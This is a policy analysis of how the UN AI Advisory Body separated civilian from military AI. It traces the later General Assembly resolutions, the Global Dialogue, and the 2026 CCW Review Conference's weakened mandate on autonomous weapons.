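The Advisory Body's views on military AI were easy to miss in its press release, but at least one large news agency put them first. Bloomberg's *UN Experts Urge Countries to Refrain From Using AI to Wage War* appeared on 19 September 2024, the day of the final report. It opens with the call for strict limits on military AI and later presents the proposed fund and AI office as "additional measures". The headline goes too far, since the members asked states to give up only those military uses that do not fully comply with international law. Bloomberg also did not mention that the proposed institutions would have no military tasks.

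### Judgements from outside and inside

In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, mentions autonomous weapons once, in a list of present dangers that he credits the members with taking seriously in a debate he considers too focused on science fiction. He does not discuss the CCW or the law of armed conflict. Most of his criticism concerns other gaps, above all the absence of the UN's human rights office from the interim report. He does find it unclear how the UN Charter's promotion of peace and security relates to AI governance and asks the members to explain this in their final report, but he does not criticize how they treated military AI.

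Kaye wrote that identifying harms is not enough, and that the final report would have to propose a governance framework for particular harms. He suggested starting with election disinformation, for which the members could identify the relevant international law and the bodies able to apply it. He added that any of the other dangers on the list, which included autonomous weapons, would do as well. Box 3 meets about half of Kaye's test. It includes the relevant law and a date for a treaty, but no forum for the negotiations and no international body for targeting software.

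Jimena Viveros, a member of the Advisory Body, directly criticized the split between civilian and military AI and wanted one binding framework for both. If she was right, the members had left some of the gravest uses of AI without an institution. A defender of the split could answer that autonomous weapons already had a forum, and that keeping weapons out of the new bodies protected agreement on everything else. Events up to December 2026 allow a partial test of both answers.

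### A Dialogue about civilian AI

Brookings recounts that the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, following a commitment in the Global Digital Compact. Two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations became institutions within a year. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, under which participants discuss cooperation and share lessons so that AI can help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. The quoted passage does not mention armed forces.

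Secretary-General Guterres was more direct when he opened the first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. "The Global Dialogue is about civilian AI," he said, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. "But AI does not respect that line." He said the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He called for a ban on autonomous weapons under international law and noted that states were already discussing the matter, but he did not ask them to widen the Dialogue.

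In the same speech, he set no such limit on the Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts were about to present their first report. But none of the three warnings he drew from their work was about war. They were about the speed of AI development, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the growing difficulty of telling true information from false.

The civilian focus does not seem to have caused much dispute at the meeting. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, list four themes for the talks: the opportunities of AI, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. They complain that AI in warfare and in domestic surveillance was "largely missing", and see this as part of a wider failure to identify which governments and companies cause harm. They want the Dialogue to develop mandatory disclosures and enforceable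 red lines, but do not propose that it take over talks on weapons. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports only civilian themes from the official summary, including computing power, skills and the protection of children.

Attendance gives some support to the argument that leaving out weapons made agreement easier. CADE reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, and Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. The Dialogue thus reached many countries that earlier AI initiatives had left out, as the Advisory Body had wanted. However, the United States stayed away or on the margins, according to Aneja and Gupta, so a civilian agenda was not enough to secure the full participation of a leading AI power. It may have helped keep other states involved,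 but no comparable meeting with a military agenda has invited the same countries.

### The rest of military AI reaches the UN

The argument that military AI already had a forum was weakest for military uses other than autonomous weapons. According to the UN disarmament office, the General Assembly first took up AI in the military domain in its 2024 session. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, three months after the final report.

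In the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), states specified that the resolution "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". They also asked Guterres to collect views on military AI, focusing on areas other than autonomous weapons, to complement the Geneva talks on those weapons. The UN now had separate discussions on civilian AI, autonomous weapons and all other military AI.

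The resolution lists several dangers that also appear in Box 3, such as a new arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to non-state groups. It adds miscalculation, escalation and biased data. It also lists possible benefits, including better protection of civilians, which Box 3 does not cover. The resolution cites the Pact for the Future, in which world leaders decided to keep assessing the risks of military AI, but not the Advisory Body. It is therefore hard to credit the Advisory Body with the resolution, though its members may have influenced some delegations.

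The resolution made few demands of governments. States affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning, and encouraged one another to hold exchanges and help poorer countries on a voluntary basis, but they did not begin negotiations. In June 2025, Guterres delivered the report they had requested, A/80/78, which summarises governments' views and includes their submissions in an annex. On 5 December 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which proposed a meeting on the subject.

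That meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, almost 21 months after the final report. Klare calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April.

Participants discussed how faster targeting leaves less time for human judgement, and how software errors could kill civilians. Some warned about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, a subject missing from Box 3. Participants' proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly's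 autumn session.

These talks weaken the complaint that the UN has no forum for most military AI, but a three-day informal exchange falls far short of an institution. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchange could develop into a consolidated forum on military AI and related issues. They expect this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

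The talks also do not solve the problem Viveros raised. The Dialogue is about civilian AI, which resolution 79/239 excludes, and states have not set up a way to pass warnings about a faulty model between the civilian and military sides.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Autonomous weapons were the case in which relying on an existing forum made most sense. The expert group in Geneva had a mandate, a 2026 deadline and more than a decade of preparatory discussion behind it. At its September 2026 session, however, opposition from the United States and Russia put agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group adopted a report, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called it "heavily watered-down". Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that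 favours a treaty, so his wording is partisan, but news agencies confirm the main facts of what happened next.

The CCW's member states had to decide what to do at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

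Most CCW parties supported a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also puts support at around 100 countries, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The Advisory Body had written of 120 supporters, but it was counting among all 193 UN members, while the CCW has only 128 parties, so the lower number does not show that support had fallen.

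A large majority was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Løvold's account traces how the proposal changed as its supporters made concessions.

| Stage of the conference | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
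| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Night of Friday to Saturday | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, around 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
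| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The final text also drops the promise that the instrument will prohibit or restrict anything, and it leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. These changes, shown in the last row, matter at least as much as the loss of the verb "negotiate", which attracted most of the attention afterwards. States have until 2028 to produce the instrument.

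States therefore missed the goal of concluding a treaty by 2026, which Guterres had set and the Advisory Body had endorsed. One passage of ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes his deadline as one for launching negotiations, an easier target that states also missed.

At the conference, the CCW's member states agreed to work on an instrument, whereas in 2023 they had asked their experts only for "elements of an instrument". The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement in a deeply divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the same phrase but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty. According to Reuters, a diplomat from a country that wanted new law found the result disappointing, though it "could have been much worse".

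### Patience or delay

Critics saw the new deadline as further delay. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year" while the weapons enable atrocities. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay puts civilians at risk. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. According to ABC News, activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already deployed in a few conflict zones, but there has been no widespread rollout. If that is accurate, states still have time to regulate these weapons before they become common, but they could lose that chance by waiting two more years.

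None of these people was judging the Advisory Body, but their argument is relevant to it because the Body urged states to conclude a treaty without saying where to negotiate it. In practice, that left the treaty in a forum where a single government could block it under the consensus rule, which was already well known in 2024. The Body could have recommended the General Assembly instead.

There are two good replies. First, a numbered recommendation would probably have changed little in Geneva. Like the appeal in Box 3, it would not have bound anyone. Guterres had more influence than his advisers and made the same request repeatedly, and Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". Second, the Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority, but opponents don't have to join it. Negotiators outside the CCW might write much stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel could still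 ignore them.

The strength of the second reply depends on what a treaty is for. If its main purpose is to restrain the leading producers of these weapons, states have a reason to stay in the CCW and accept slow progress. A treaty among willing states would make sense if around 100 of them want to bind themselves and hope to put pressure on the others. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials also think states should be prepared to consider a new process. After November 2026, their case is stronger than when the Advisory Body wrote its final report, because the expert group has used up the time states gave it without producing a treaty mandate.

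### The calls of 23 and 24 November 2026

Two days after the conference ended, Guterres made another large request. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he called on states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint from the UN's news service, lists what it would include:

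- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support to help every country put these into practice.

Military uses are not on the list. Guterres raised them at the same summit, warning that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI. He called it "absolutely unacceptable" that a machine could choose whom to kill and repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he presented that as a separate demand.

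He kept to this division the next day, even when addressing the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told its members that they must use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to build cooperation on frontier AI, including the risk framework. He then said that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting and that putting AI into nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe". He added that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, which raised questions about accountability. Yet he again called on states to urgently start negotiating a legal instrument that would cover only autonomous weapons.

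The risk framework could still affect armed forces indirectly. Independent evaluators who test an advanced model for dangerous errors may find flaws that matter to a defence ministry using the same model. But nothing in the proposal, as Guterres described it, would require the ministry to act on their findings.
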